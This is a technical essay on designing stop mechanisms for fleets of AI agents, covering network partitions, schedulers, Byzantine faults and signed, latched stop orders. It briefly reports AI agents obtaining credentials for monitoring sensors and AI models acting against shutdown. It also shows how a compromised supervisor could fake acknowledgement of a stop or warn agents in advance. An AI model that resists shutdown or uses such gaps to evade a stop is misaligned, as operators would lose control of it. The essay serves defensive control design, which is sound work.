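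The other method leaves the old copy alone and has the resource reject its commands. The basic idea is in Nelson's epochs, where a machine that has moved to a new epoch ignores calls from the old one. In the invoice example, each copy of the agent gets a number that it must include in every payment request. The old copy has number 7 and its replacement has number 8. The payment service stores the highest number it has received and rejects any request with a lower one.

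The payment service will accept requests numbered 7 until it has received an 8, so the controller should register the new number before it starts the new copy. The service should confirm the registration only when it has completed or cancelled every request it had accepted from copy 7. The new copy can then read which invoices are paid and continue from there. If the old copy resumes an hour later and sends a request, or one of its earlier payment orders arrives late, the service will reject it.

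The controller has to reach the payment service but not the silent machine. The replacement needs the payment service too, so waiting for that connection adds little delay. Having the resource refuse the old copy's requests is therefore better than cutting the power wherever the resource supports it, although the old copy keeps running and using electricity until somebody finds it.

Many resources can't check such a number. An agent may use 20 services, and each would have to enforce the rule separately. For a service that doesn't, the controller can sometimes block the old copy by giving the replacement a new password and cancelling the old password. This works only if the service checks the password on every request. Some services check it once and then issue a pass that stays valid for an hour, so the old copy can keep using the service until its pass expires.

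## What machines do when the network splits

A payment service can lock out an old copy of an agent because the service and the controller can still reach each other. A shared record can replace the stop message in a similar way. The controller writes "stopped" in the record, and every agent reads the record before each action, so nobody has to find the agents or send them anything. But an agent cut off from the record by a partition can't read it, so the agent's designer has to decide in advance what it should do when that happens.

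In 2000, Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved it in 2002, and engineers now call the result the CAP theorem. It uses the three words in a narrow sense:

- Consistency means that the record behaves like a single copy handling one operation at a time. Once a write has completed, every read that starts later returns that value or a newer one.
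- Availability means that every request to a working machine eventually gets a response.
- Partition tolerance means that the other two properties hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

### One agent on the wrong side

Suppose the controller and the main copy of the record are in London, and an agent that pays invoices is in Tokyo with its own copy. The status in both copies is "running" when the link between the cities fails.

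Gilbert and Lynch's proof compares two runs. In the first, the controller writes "stopped". Availability requires the write to complete even though no message leaves London. In the second, nobody writes anything. The agent reads the record, and availability requires that it get an answer. The only correct answer is "running", so the agent pays an invoice.

A third run combines the first two. The controller writes "stopped" at 12:00 and the write completes. The agent reads the record at 12:01. Nothing from London has reached Tokyo, so the agent has the same information as in the second run and gets the same answer. It pays an invoice a minute after the completed stop, which violates consistency.

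A designer can avoid the contradiction by requiring the agent to get a fresh answer from London before it acts. The agent then halts during every partition, even when nobody has ordered a stop. The designer can instead let the agent use its own copy and accept that it may act after a completed stop. A third option is to make the controller's write wait until Tokyo confirms it. No agent then acts after a completed stop, but only because the stop stays incomplete during the partition. The console correctly shows the stop as pending, but the agent keeps paying invoices.

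Clocks don't remove the choice between always giving an agent an answer and ensuring that it never acts after a completed stop. Gilbert and Lynch proved a second version of their impossibility result for machines that have timers and a network that either delivers each message within a known time limit or loses it. Timers do let an agent conclude from an overdue reply that the network lost a message. On an asynchronous network, an agent can't tell a lost message from a late one, so an agent that always gets an answer may act after a completed stop even when every message eventually arrives.

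With timers, a designer can also limit how long the error lasts after the connection returns. Gilbert and Lynch describe a central machine that resends the newest value until every other machine acknowledges it. With a ten-second limit, once the network has gone more than ten seconds without losing a message, any agent that reads the record will find every stop that completed before those ten seconds began.

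Even with a perfectly consistent record, an agent may act just after a stop. It may read "running" at 12:00:00, the controller may complete a stop at 12:00:01, and the agent may pay at 12:00:02. Consistency guarantees only that reads starting after the write will see the stop, and this read started before it. To prevent this, the payment service must itself check the record as part of making the payment.

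If the stop record were kept on a single machine, every agent would halt whenever that machine crashed, so designers usually keep several copies and rely on a majority, or quorum. With five copies, the controller writes to at least three and each agent reads at least three. Any two groups of three share at least one copy, so an agent that reaches three will see any stop command that was written to three. An agent that can reach only two should treat itself as cut off.

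### What the theorem leaves out

Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, argues that these definitions are too far from practice to guide most design choices. Availability in the theorem has no deadline, so a response that takes a week counts. But it also requires an answer from every working machine, including one with no connection to anything. Under this definition, a database that is up 99.99% of the time is "unavailable" if one isolated copy has to refuse requests.

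The definition also exempts failed machines. If a machine deliberately crashes when it loses contact, the theorem requires no response from it, and the system still counts as available. Kleppmann considers this a defect, because a system whose machines had all crashed would also count as available. For stop commands, though, an agent that shuts itself down when it loses contact is a serious design option. It technically meets all three requirements, but the theorem does not cover the downsides of shutting down.

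Waiting can also meet the formal definition of availability, which requires only that each request eventually receive a response. If every partition eventually ends, an agent can wait three days for its answer, then continue, and still meet that definition. Kleppmann concludes that the original proof of the CAP theorem needs partitions that may last forever. He also objects to the popular summary "pick two of three", because partitions happen whether or not a designer picks them. The designer chooses only what the system does during one.

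He would rather measure availability as the share of requests that get an answer within a limit, such as 500 milliseconds, and ask how that share changes as the network slows down. This measure accounts for delay, which CAP ignores. Abadi had pointed out that consistency takes time even when nothing is broken, and summed up both trade-offs as PACELC: if there is a Partition, choose between Availability and Consistency; Else, choose between Latency and Consistency. *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2023) likewise describes systems that choose consistency as slow to respond over long distances.

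Part of that delay is unavoidable. Kleppmann cites a proof by Attiya and Welch that operations on a consistent record can't all be faster than half the uncertainty in the network's delay. If messages take between 10 and 200 milliseconds, the uncertainty is 190 milliseconds, so some operations must take at least 95.

An AI agent can often check before every action with little delay. If a language model takes five seconds to choose an action and the check takes a tenth of a second, checking every action makes the agent 2% slower. The same check can slow a script that the agent has started far more. A script that deletes 1,000 files a second would delete fewer than ten a second if it had to check before each one. If it checked once a second instead, it could delete up to 1,000 files after a completed stop.

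### Choosing for each action

The choice can differ for each operation an agent performs. Kleppmann analyses each operation separately, and some never need to wait for the network. For example, a calendar app lets its user add an appointment while offline and sends the change later. Cash machines have long worked offline as well.

A designer could sort the actions of an office agent like this.

| Action | While the agent is cut off | Reason |
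|---|---|---|
| Read files on its own machine | Allow | Changes nothing |
| Draft a report | Allow | Somebody can delete the draft |
| Send an email | Hold until the connection returns | Nobody can recall it |
| Pay an invoice | Refuse, or allow up to a small total | Hard to reverse |
| Delete shared data | Refuse | May be impossible to reverse |
| Give another agent a task | Refuse | Spreads work that the stop would have to find |

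The rules hold only if software outside the agent enforces them, such as a program that all the agent's tool calls pass through. That program has to be on the agent's side of the partition, or it can't communicate with the agent.

When the connection returns, the program should read the record before it releases any held actions, and discard them if it finds a stop. Suppose an agent has 40 emails waiting and the controller issued a stop during the partition. If the program releases the emails before it reads the record, it sends all 40 at once even though the operator had already forbidden sending them.

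A spending limit caps how much agents can spend while the network is split. If 300 cut-off agents may each spend £50, they can spend at most £15,000 in total, however long the partition lasts. Each agent has to store its running total on disk, since otherwise it could crash, restart and spend its £50 again.

"Read" is the weakest category in the table. Some of the secrets that OpenAI's agents read in July 2026 were credentials, which can give access to other systems. A request for a web page can also carry data out in its address. A safer rule would let a cut-off agent read only what it needs for its current task, and nothing from outside its machine.

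Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes a stricter design in which secure hardware checks each agent's rules once per period, and the agent halts completely if a partition outlasts the period. The period is 60 seconds in the paper's main example, a hospital group with 5,000 agents that each make 100 recommendations an hour. If all the agents lost contact just after a check, they could make about 8,300 more recommendations in total under old rules before halting.

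Sharma argues that in safety-critical settings halting is "strictly preferable" to working under rules that may be out of date. That seems too strong for the paper's own case, dosing cancer drugs for children, where a missing recommendation can also do harm if no doctor is ready to take over. The evidence for the design is also limited. Sharma checked a small formal model with 324 distinct states but has not yet tested the system on production hardware.

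### How often networks split

How machines behave during a partition matters because partitions can be frequent and long. In *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems*, Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues (2018) gathered published figures and concluded that partitions in working networks happen as often as once a week and take from tens of minutes to hours to repair. Failures of the switches that connect single racks of servers caused 40 partitions in two years at Google and 70% of downtime at Microsoft.

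Turner and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, studied five years of records from CENIC, a network that spans California. They found more than 500 partitions, or about one every four days. The median partition lasted 2.7 minutes when caused by software and 32 minutes when caused by hardware, but one in twenty hardware partitions lasted more than 3.7 days.

Outage figures are less direct, because they count only the partitions that customers noticed. Gunawi and colleagues examined 597 outages of web and cloud services from 2009 to 2015. *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (Meza, 2018) reports that network incidents contributed to 15% of them, making networks the second most common cause. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) reports that partitions caused 8% of outages in Google's Spanner database. Spanner runs on Google's own network, where its engineers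 control the routes, so a company that rents its connections probably won't do as well.

In the newest measurements, published in *Understanding Partial Reachability in the Internet Core*, Baltra, Saluja and colleagues (2026) looked across the whole internet for networks that some observers could reach and others could not. They found that these partial failures were at least as common as complete outages, although much of their data dates from 2017 to 2020. When they compared their detections with a second measurement system, between 42% and 82% were confirmed, depending on how strictly they counted.

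For three hours in October 2017, an observer in Los Angeles could reach 1,716 blocks of addresses in five Polish networks that four other observers could not. Customers of two large carriers, Hurricane Electric and Cogent, have been unable to reach each other over IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, since at least 2009 because the companies disagree about exchanging traffic. A stop command resent over that route might not arrive until the companies reach an agreement.

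Baltra and colleagues also counted how often an observer lost contact with most of the internet. They found 23 such events at six sites over three years, or about 1.3 per site per year. At that rate, a company with agents at 50 similar sites would have a site cut off more than once a week.

Partial splits vary widely in length. Baltra and colleagues attribute 45% of them to brief changes in routing, while 7% of the events account for 90% of the total time. The median length is therefore the wrong one to plan for in an emergency, because if a stop command sent at a random moment runs into a partial split, the chance is about nine in ten that the split is one of the long-lived 7%.

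### When the shared record fails

Alquraan and colleagues examined 136 failures that network partitions caused in 25 widely used systems, including databases, file systems and schedulers. About 80% were catastrophic, meaning that the system crashed or broke one of its guarantees, and 90% gave no warning. In 21%, the damage remained after the network recovered.

These percentages describe reported failures, not partitions in general. The researchers left out low-priority reports and any failure that a simple crash could also have caused, and they found 32 of the failures themselves with a testing tool. The study still shows that a stop record is no more reliable than the database that holds it.

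Two of the faults the researchers describe would be especially bad for a stop record. Many databases elect one machine as leader, and when a partition isolates the leader, the others elect a new one. In MongoDB, VoltDB and RethinkDB, the researchers found cases where the old leader kept answering reads from its own copy. An agent cut off alongside an old leader would keep reading "running", with no sign that anything was wrong.

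The second fault appears when the network recovers. Some databases chose the new leader by a simple test, such as which machine had the longest log. A machine from the smaller side could win and erase what the larger side had written. If the erased entry was "stopped", agents that had halted correctly would read "running" and go back to work. An agent that latches its stop on its own disk is safe from this, because it stays stopped until it receives an explicit restart order.

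Isolating a single machine was enough to trigger 88% of the failures. A company can therefore test for most of them cheaply by disconnecting one machine at a time from a small copy of the system and checking what the others do.

### Partial and one-way splits

The CAP proof divides the machines cleanly into two groups, but 29% of the 136 failures came from partial partitions, in which two groups can't reach each other but a third can reach both. *Partial Network Partitioning* (Alkhatib, Udayashankar and colleagues, 2022) examines 54 such failures in 13 systems and attributes most of them to the assumption that a machine one program can't reach must be down for everybody.

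A partial partition can give a system two active controllers. An early version of the software that ran Google's internal network had a main controller and a standby. When the two lost contact, the standby took over as if the main one had failed, although both could still reach the switches. With AI agents, one controller could keep launching agents while the other was trying to stop them.

Some systems shut down machines until all the remaining ones can reach each other directly. VoltDB keeps the largest fully connected group, but if that group lacks any part of the data, the whole database shuts down. Alkhatib and colleagues calculated that with three copies of each part, the chance of a complete shutdown is more than 50% when 10% of the machines are isolated and about 90% when 20% are.

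Often nothing needs to be shut down, because messages can travel through the third group. Alkhatib and colleagues built a program called Nifty that detects the split and routes traffic around it. With Nifty, every machine has to send regular heartbeats to every other, which works for a small cluster but creates far too much traffic for a large fleet. A stop command can take the same detour without Nifty if supervisors forward it to each other, as they do in gossip. Agents can use the detour too, so an agent cut off from its controller by a partial partition may still be able to recruit others.

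One-way splits caused only 2% of the failures, but heartbeats, a common way to monitor machines, can miss them. The file system HDFS still treated a machine as healthy when it could send heartbeats but not receive requests. In the same situation, a controller would receive an agent's heartbeats on time while its stop commands failed to reach the agent. The agent can detect this fault because it has stopped hearing from the controller. The controller can detect it only by sending a message that requires a reply.

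### Kubernetes, Borg and Nomad

Most operators run agents under a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to machines and replaces jobs that fail. They stop an agent by deleting its job rather than writing their own stop system. What happens to a job on an unreachable machine therefore depends on the scheduler.

Schedulers usually treat a machine that stops responding as failed and start its jobs somewhere else. If the machine has only lost contact with the scheduler, both copies run. Alquraan and colleagues describe a case of this in MapReduce, which processes large data sets. The program in charge of a job lost contact with the scheduler but could still reach the machines doing the work. It finished the job and returned a result, and a second copy then did the same job and returned another.

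Kubernetes, the most widely used scheduler, keeps a record of every job, and a program called the kubelet starts and stops the jobs on each machine. If a machine stops reporting, Kubernetes marks it unreachable within about a minute. By default it then waits 300 seconds before marking the machine's jobs for deletion. The kubelet can't receive the deletion while it is cut off, so the jobs keep running.

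Kubernetes normally lists a deleted job on a disconnected machine as "terminating" until the kubelet on that machine confirms that the job has ended. This label is accurate but easy to misread. An operator can also force the deletion, which removes the job from the record without waiting for confirmation. The job then disappears from the list of running jobs even though the agent is still running. When the kubelet reconnects and finds the job missing from the record, it ends the job.

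Kubernetes may start a replacement before then, depending on the type of job. It replaces an ordinary interchangeable copy as soon as it marks the old one for deletion. For a StatefulSet, a type meant for jobs that must not run twice under the same identity, it waits for confirmation that the old copy has stopped. Forcing the deletion removes that protection, so an operator should first make sure that the old machine is off or that other services will refuse its requests.

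Google runs its own jobs on Borg, which it described publicly in 2015. The master polls each machine every few seconds, and after several missed replies it marks the machine as down and reschedules its jobs on other machines. A machine that loses contact with the master keeps running its jobs, so that a failure of the master doesn't take down every service at Google. When contact returns, the master tells the machine to kill any jobs that have been rescheduled. Borg also limits how fast it reschedules jobs from unreachable machines, because it can't distinguish a mass failure from a partition.

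Nomad, from the software company HashiCorp, has similar defaults. If a machine misses its heartbeat deadline, Nomad waits ten more seconds, then usually starts replacement copies of its jobs while the old ones keep running. An operator can set a time after which a disconnected machine stops the job by itself, but this setting, currently called "stop_on_client_after", is off by default.

| Scheduler | Job on a cut-off machine | Replacement starts | Old copy ends |
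|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Keeps running | About six minutes after contact is lost, for ordinary jobs | When the machine reconnects |
| Borg, as described in 2015 | Keeps running | After several missed polls | When the machine reconnects |
| Nomad, default | Keeps running | Ten seconds after a missed heartbeat deadline | When the machine reconnects |
| Nomad, with the setting on | Runs until the set time | The same, by default | At the set time |

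All three schedulers favour keeping jobs running, which suits the web services they mostly handle. *Resilience Evaluation of Kubernetes in Cloud-Edge Environments via Failure Injection* (2025) found experimentally that partitions hardly affected services that kept their data nearby and depended little on other machines. Losing contact with its controller would affect an agent built that way just as little.

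A company that stops its agents by deleting their jobs should therefore assume that any agents cut off from the network are still working. It can have each machine stop its agents on a timer, as Nomad's setting does, and then the main decision is how long the timer should run. Nomad's client program has to be running to enforce the setting, so if it has crashed, the agent may keep working past the limit.

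## Faulty and hostile machines

Most methods for spreading a stop command, confirming it and coping with a network partition assume that a machine either follows its program or goes silent. A machine with a Byzantine fault may instead send "stop" to one neighbour and "continue" to another, or forward an order nobody gave. Hostile software or a failing chip can cause such a fault.

Byzantine faults are named after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which a commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants. Any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent.

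### One faulty machine in three

In the example of the two robot arms carrying a steel beam, a central controller now sends each arm's computer either "stop" or "continue". Both arms must do the same thing, and if the controller is working, they must follow its command. One of the three machines may be faulty, and the others have no information about which one.

In the first case, the controller works and sends "stop" to both arms, but the right arm's computer is faulty and tells the left arm's computer that it received "continue". The left arm has to stop, because a working controller ordered it to.

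In the second case, the controller is faulty. It sends "stop" to the left computer and "continue" to the right one, which truthfully reports "continue" to the left. The left computer has received the same messages as in the first case, so it stops its arm. By the same reasoning, the right computer has to obey "continue", because the left computer might be the faulty one. The beam falls because the right arm keeps moving after the left one has stopped.

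Sending more messages doesn't help if the faulty machine keeps its answers consistent. Lamport and colleagues warn against trusting informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, but a rigorous proof confirms it. They also show that coping with *m* faulty machines takes at least 3*m* + 1 machines. For example, if six machines could cope with two faulty ones, three computers could each simulate two of the six. One faulty computer would then produce only two faulty machines, so the three computers could cope with one fault, which is impossible.

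Allowing some slack in the timing doesn't help either. Suppose the controller sends a time, and the arms only have to act within ten minutes of that time and of each other. Three machines that could do this could also solve the original problem, by using 1:00 to mean "stop" and 2:00 to mean "continue". An arm that settles on 1:10 or earlier stops, and one that settles on 1:50 or later continues. An arm that settles on a time in between copies the other arm's decision, or uses an agreed default if the other arm is in between too.

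Random choices help only a little. *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements* (Graham and Yao, 1989) proved that the best three-machine protocol succeeds about 61.8% of the time if the faulty machine can see the others' messages before it sends its own. In one protocol that achieves this, the left computer obeys the controller with probability 61.8%, does the opposite otherwise, and tells the right computer what it chose. If the right computer received a different order from the controller, it follows that order 61.8% of the time. Even when nothing is faulty, at least one arm disobeys the controller 38.2% of the time.

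A fourth machine solves the problem. With one controller and three recipients, each recipient forwards the order it received to the other two, and each then follows the majority of the three orders it has. A single faulty recipient is outvoted. If the controller is faulty, all three recipients hold the same three orders and reach the same result. This takes nine messages. Tolerating two faults takes seven machines and 156 messages, and tolerating three takes ten machines and 3,609.

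### What signatures change

The three-machine argument holds only if a faulty machine can misreport what it received. Digital signatures prevent that, because only the holder of a secret key can produce one and anyone can check it. In the first case, the right-hand computer can no longer claim that the controller sent it "continue", because it has no such order signed by the controller.

In the second case, the controller has signed both "stop" and "continue". Once the two computers exchange their orders, each has both contradictory orders and can detect that the controller is faulty. They then apply a rule agreed in advance, so both arms do the same thing.

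Lamport and colleagues extend this to any number of faulty machines. Each machine adds its signature to a new order and passes it on. To cope with *m* faults, orders collect up to *m* + 1 signatures. If an order has *m* + 1 signatures, at least one is from a working machine that has sent the order to everybody. According to Katz's *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement* (2021), broadcast on a synchronous network without prior setup is possible only if fewer than a third of the machines are corrupt. If the machines already have one another's public keys for checking signatures, it is possible even if all but one are corrupt.

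Both of the 1982 methods need a limit on message delay, because a recipient has to know when to stop waiting for further orders.

### Bracha's broadcast with four machines

Bracha's broadcast, published in *Asynchronous byzantine agreement protocols* (1987), works without signatures or a limit on message delay. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *Living with Asynchrony* (2020), it needs only authenticated channels, which let a recipient tell which machine sent a message. It tolerates *f* faulty machines out of *n* if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1.

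An example system has four recipients, A to D, of which at most one is faulty. The controller is a separate machine and may be faulty too. Each recipient counts its own messages along with the others'.

1. The controller sends its order to all four recipients.
2. Each recipient sends everybody an "echo" of the first order it receives, and ignores any other order from the controller.
3. A recipient with three echoes of the same order sends everybody a "ready" message for it. It also does this if it has two "ready" messages for that order.
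4. A recipient with three "ready" messages for the same order delivers it and acts on it.

*Order Fairness Evaluation of DAG-based ledgers* (2025) gives the general thresholds, which work out as follows.

| What a recipient needs | General rule | 4 machines, 1 faulty | 100 machines, 33 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echoes before it sends "ready" | More than (*n* + *f*)/2 | 3 | 67 |
| "Ready" messages that also make it send "ready" | *f* + 1 | 2 | 34 |
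| "Ready" messages before it delivers | 2*f* + 1 | 3 | 67 |

The echo threshold prevents contradictory deliveries. Any two groups of three recipients out of four share at least two members. At least one of those two is working, and it echoed only one order, so two different orders can't both get three echoes. The lower "ready" threshold can't introduce a second order, because at least one of the two "ready" messages comes from a working machine.

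The delivery threshold ensures that either all the working machines deliver the order or none does. If A has three "ready" messages, at least two came from working machines. Those two reach every other working machine and make it send "ready" too. There are at least three working machines, so each eventually has three "ready" messages.

Suppose a faulty controller sends "stop" to A and B and "continue" to C and D. If all four recipients work, each order gets two echoes, one short of the threshold, so no recipient sends "ready" or delivers either order. The protocol allows this, and *Atomic Read/Write Memory in Signature-free Byzantine Asynchronous Message-passing Systems* (2016) points out that working machines may never deliver a faulty sender's message. The recipients have not contradicted each other, but A and B received a stop and their agents are still running.

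If D is faulty, it can determine whether the stop goes through, but it can't make the other three machines reach different outcomes. Suppose D echoes "stop" to A and "continue" to B and C. A now has three echoes of "stop" and sends "ready". If D also sends "ready" to B, then B has two "ready" messages and sends its own. C receives "ready" from A and B and does the same, and all three working machines deliver "stop", even though the controller told C to continue. If D withholds its "ready" from B and C, none of the three delivers anything.

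The protocol scales poorly to a large fleet. With 30,000 machines, the echo and "ready" steps take 1.8 billion messages. *Amortized Asynchronous Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Optimal Resilience* (2026) cites a proof by Dolev and Reischuk that, in the worst case, any deterministic protocol of this kind needs a number of messages proportional to the square of the number of machines.

In *Scalable Byzantine Reliable Broadcast*, Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2019) avoid that overhead by accepting a tiny chance of failure. Each machine checks with a random sample of the others, and the number of messages it handles grows only with the logarithm of the fleet's size. The researchers calculate that the chance of failure can be as low as 10⁻¹⁶ with thousands of machines.

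### Why a latched stop needs less

Bracha's protocol left A and B running because it gives "stop" and "continue" equal priority. A stop command doesn't need the protocol's protection against conflicting messages if "stop" always overrides "continue". Each supervisor can halt its agent on receiving the first validly signed stop, store the order and forward it to the others. The stop stays in effect even if a "continue" arrives later.

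With the same faulty controller, A and B halt immediately and forward the signed stop command to C and D, which check the signature and halt too. If D is faulty, it can keep its own agent running and not forward the command, but C still receives it from A and B.

The signed-message method of Lamport and colleagues lets the designer choose how machines resolve contradictory orders. If the rule is "stop if any of the orders is a stop", a machine can act on the first signed stop it receives without waiting for further orders. It therefore no longer needs a limit on message delay to act correctly, although without one the stop may arrive late.

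The first layer of Guerraoui and colleagues' system works in nearly the same way. Each machine accepts a signed message on first receipt and spreads it by gossip. If the sender works, its message gets delivered, and if one working machine delivers a message, the others very probably do too. A faulty sender can still get different machines to accept different messages. The system adds more layers to prevent this, but a latched stop doesn't need them.

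A latched stop can also work when one-third or more of the supervisors are compromised. If 90 of 100 are compromised, the other ten will still halt, provided one of them receives the command and they can reach each other without going through the 90.

With these orders, a controller that contradicts itself can at worst cause a false stop. Any compromised supervisor could also cause one by forging a stop order and forwarding it, unless orders must be signed with the controller's key. An attacker who has that key might also be able to sign a restart, so restarts need stronger protection than stops.

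Another weakness of forwarding is that a compromised supervisor may receive the stop before other machines do and warn their agents, giving them a few seconds to hand their work to someone else. *Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Causal Ordering* (Barbaraci and Cachin, 2026) studies a similar attack, in which a machine sees somebody else's request in transit and gets its own in first. The paper's protocol hides each message cryptographically until enough machines have fixed its place in the order. A stop sent this way would give agents less warning, but no supervisor could halt its agent until five rounds of messages were complete, so halting on receipt is probably better.

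### Who should be able to issue a stop

If stop commands are signed with a single key, an attacker who steals it can halt the fleet, and one who destroys it can prevent anyone from ordering a stop. The usual remedy is to give separate keys to *n* issuers and have each machine obey a stop only if *m* of the issuers have signed it.

Suppose a stop command needs signatures from *m* of *n* issuers, and up to *f* issuers are compromised. The compromised issuers can sign a false stop together, so *m* must be at least *f* + 1 to prevent forgery. They can also refuse to sign a genuine stop, so *m* can be at most *n* − *f*, the number of issuers that remain. Both conditions can hold only if *n* is at least 2*f* + 1. Tolerating one compromised issuer therefore takes three issuers and two signatures, and tolerating two takes five issuers and three signatures.

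| Signatures required | Compromised issuers needed to forge a stop | Compromised issuers needed to block one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

Issuers can also be asleep or cut off by a network partition. They can't forge anything, but their signatures are still missing. If *c* further issuers may be unreachable, *m* can be at most *n* − *f* − *c*, and *n* must be at least 2*f* + *c* + 1. Tolerating one compromised issuer and one sleeping issuer therefore takes at least four issuers, with two signatures required when there are four.

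This is fewer than the 3*f* + 1 that Bracha's protocol needs, because two contradictory orders may both be valid. Ruling that out requires any two groups of *m* signers to share more than *f* members, so that at least one honest issuer would have to sign both orders. Then *m* must be more than (*n* + *f*)/2, which is Bracha's echo threshold. Since *m* still can't exceed *n* − *f*, *n* must be more than 3*f*.

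Stops and restarts can require different numbers of signatures. For agents that could do serious damage, one signature out of five might be enough for a stop, with three needed for a restart. Two compromised issuers could then cause false stops but could not restart anything, and the three honest issuers could restart the stopped agents. They would also need a way to cancel the stolen keys, or the attacker could keep signing new stops. Where a false stop is dangerous, as in a hospital, requiring two signatures out of three for a stop would make more sense, although finding a second signer takes time.

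The calculation counts compromises, so it's only useful if the keys are hard to steal together. An attacker who breaks into a password store holding five keys can steal all five.

### Voting in industrial safety systems

Industrial engineers face the same choice with sensors. In a chemical plant, a safety system separate from the normal controls may shut down a reactor when the pressure gets too high. Under one-of-two voting, written 1oo2, either of two sensors can trigger the shutdown. Under two-of-three voting, or 2oo3, at least two of three sensors have to agree.

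The table assumes that each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a dangerous pressure and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, and that the sensors fail independently. Real sensors have different failure rates, but the pattern is the same.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| One of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
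| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

One-of-two voting is the best at catching danger but nearly doubles the false stops. Two-of-three voting greatly reduces both missed dangers and false stops, but it needs a third sensor. While one sensor is out for repair, staff can run the other two as one-of-two.

These figures don't hold when failures share a cause. If a bad calibration affects all the sensors 0.1% of the time, neither arrangement can miss fewer than 0.1% of dangers. Three controllers running identical software have the same problem, because an attacker who can break into one can probably break into all of them.

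A hostile sensor is worse than an unreliable one. Under one-of-two voting, an attacker who controls one sensor can cause a false stop at any time but can't prevent a genuine one. Under two-of-three voting, the attacker can neither cause a false stop nor prevent a genuine one, as the 2*f* + 1 rule predicts for one compromised member.

Voting can also fail when several computers read the same input. Lamport and colleagues point out that computers connected to the same wire may still read different values, because a faulty device can send a marginal signal that some read as 0 and others as 1. Such a signal on an emergency-stop wire could halt one robot arm and leave the other moving. If every computer that reads "stop" forwards it, the other arm will halt too, but possibly too late to save the beam.

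### When controllers have to agree first

Some decisions allow only one answer, so machines must agree on them. Barbaraci and Cachin give the example of a registry that assigns names to clients. It can register different names at the same time without settling their order, and needs agreement only when two clients want the same name. Stop orders don't conflict in this way, since a machine can obey any number of them. But machines must agree on which of them will run the replacement for a failed agent. They must also agree on changes to the list of issuers, because if London replaces a stolen key with one new key and Tokyo replaces it with another, machines may end up obeying different people.

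These decisions need consensus, which means that every working machine eventually decides the same thing. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus on an asynchronous network if even one machine may crash. The result holds even if no machine is hostile and the network delivers every message exactly once. The proof assumes that machines have no timeouts and cannot tell a crashed machine from a slow one.

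Suppose three consoles vote on whether to change an issuer's key. If all vote no, the answer must be no, and if all vote yes, it must be yes. If the votes always settled the answer in advance, then as they were switched from no to yes one at a time, switching one console's vote, say Ben's, would change the answer. But Ben's console might crash before it sends anything. The other two would then have to decide without it, and they would give the same answer whichever way Ben voted, because they would have the same information. So for at least one set of votes, the answer is still open at the start and depends on timing.

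The second part of the proof shows that delays can keep the answer undecided forever. If delivering the next message due would settle the answer however long the network held it back, the answer would have to depend on when a second message arrived. It would be yes if the second message came after the first and no if it came before.

If the two messages go to different consoles, their order can't matter, because the consoles end up in the same state either way. If both go to the same console, that console might go silent just after receiving them. The others would have to decide without knowing which message came first, so their answer would be wrong for one of the two orders. Both possibilities lead to a contradiction, so the network can always deliver each message in turn at some point that leaves the answer open. The consoles then never decide, even though all the messages arrive and no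 console crashes.

Databases use commit protocols to decide whether to complete a transaction. Fischer and colleagues conclude that every asynchronous commit protocol has a "window of vulnerability" in which one slow machine can hold up all the others indefinitely. They do not claim that consensus is impossible in practice. Ben-Or published a protocol in 1983 that uses random choices and reaches a decision with probability 1 as long as a majority of the machines keep working. Other protocols use timeouts and never produce two different answers, but they may produce no answer until the network improves.

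A key change or a restart can wait out a stall like this, but no stop should have to wait for the controllers to reach consensus. Collecting *m* signatures is simpler because the issuers aren't choosing between alternatives, but they can still get stuck if the rules are too strict. Suppose Ana signs "halt all payment agents" while Ben signs "halt all agents in Tokyo". If two signatures have to be on the same order, neither order is valid. It is better for each machine to count the issuers whose orders cover it, so that the payment agents in Tokyo halt immediately.

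### When a compromised machine acknowledges a stop

No number of signatures or votes can make a compromised recipient obey. It can receive a valid stop, acknowledge it and carry on.

The controller can't tell from messages alone whether a machine has halted its agent, because a compromised machine can send exactly the same replies as an honest one while its agent keeps working. Signed replies do not help, because the compromised machine has its own key. Asking other machines helps only if they can observe something besides the compromised machine's replies, such as its network traffic. In tests, AI models have sometimes acted against attempts to shut them down, so a stop system should not depend on the agent's cooperation.

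Some servers contain a security chip that signs a record of the software the machine loaded at startup. The controller then has to trust the chip instead of the software, which is an improvement. But the record mainly covers startup, and an agent may have changed a great deal since then.

Enforcement therefore has to depend on something the recipient does not control, such as the payment service that rejects requests from an outdated copy of an agent, a switch that cuts the machine's power or network connection, or the service that runs the agent's language model. A supervisor on the same machine is still the quickest way to halt a cooperative agent, but it is a poor last line of defence because an agent that gains full control of the machine also controls the supervisor.

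The enforcer's independence depends on who can send it commands. A network switch offers little protection if its administrator password is in a file that the agent can read. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own monitoring sensors. The enforcer should accept commands only over a connection that agents can't reach, and its keys should be stored elsewhere.

Two enforcers are better than one if either can stop the agent alone, as in one-of-two voting. For example, the controller can order the network switch to disconnect a machine and the model service to refuse its requests. A hostile agent then has to defeat both to carry on as before, although only the switch can cut off scripts that are already running.

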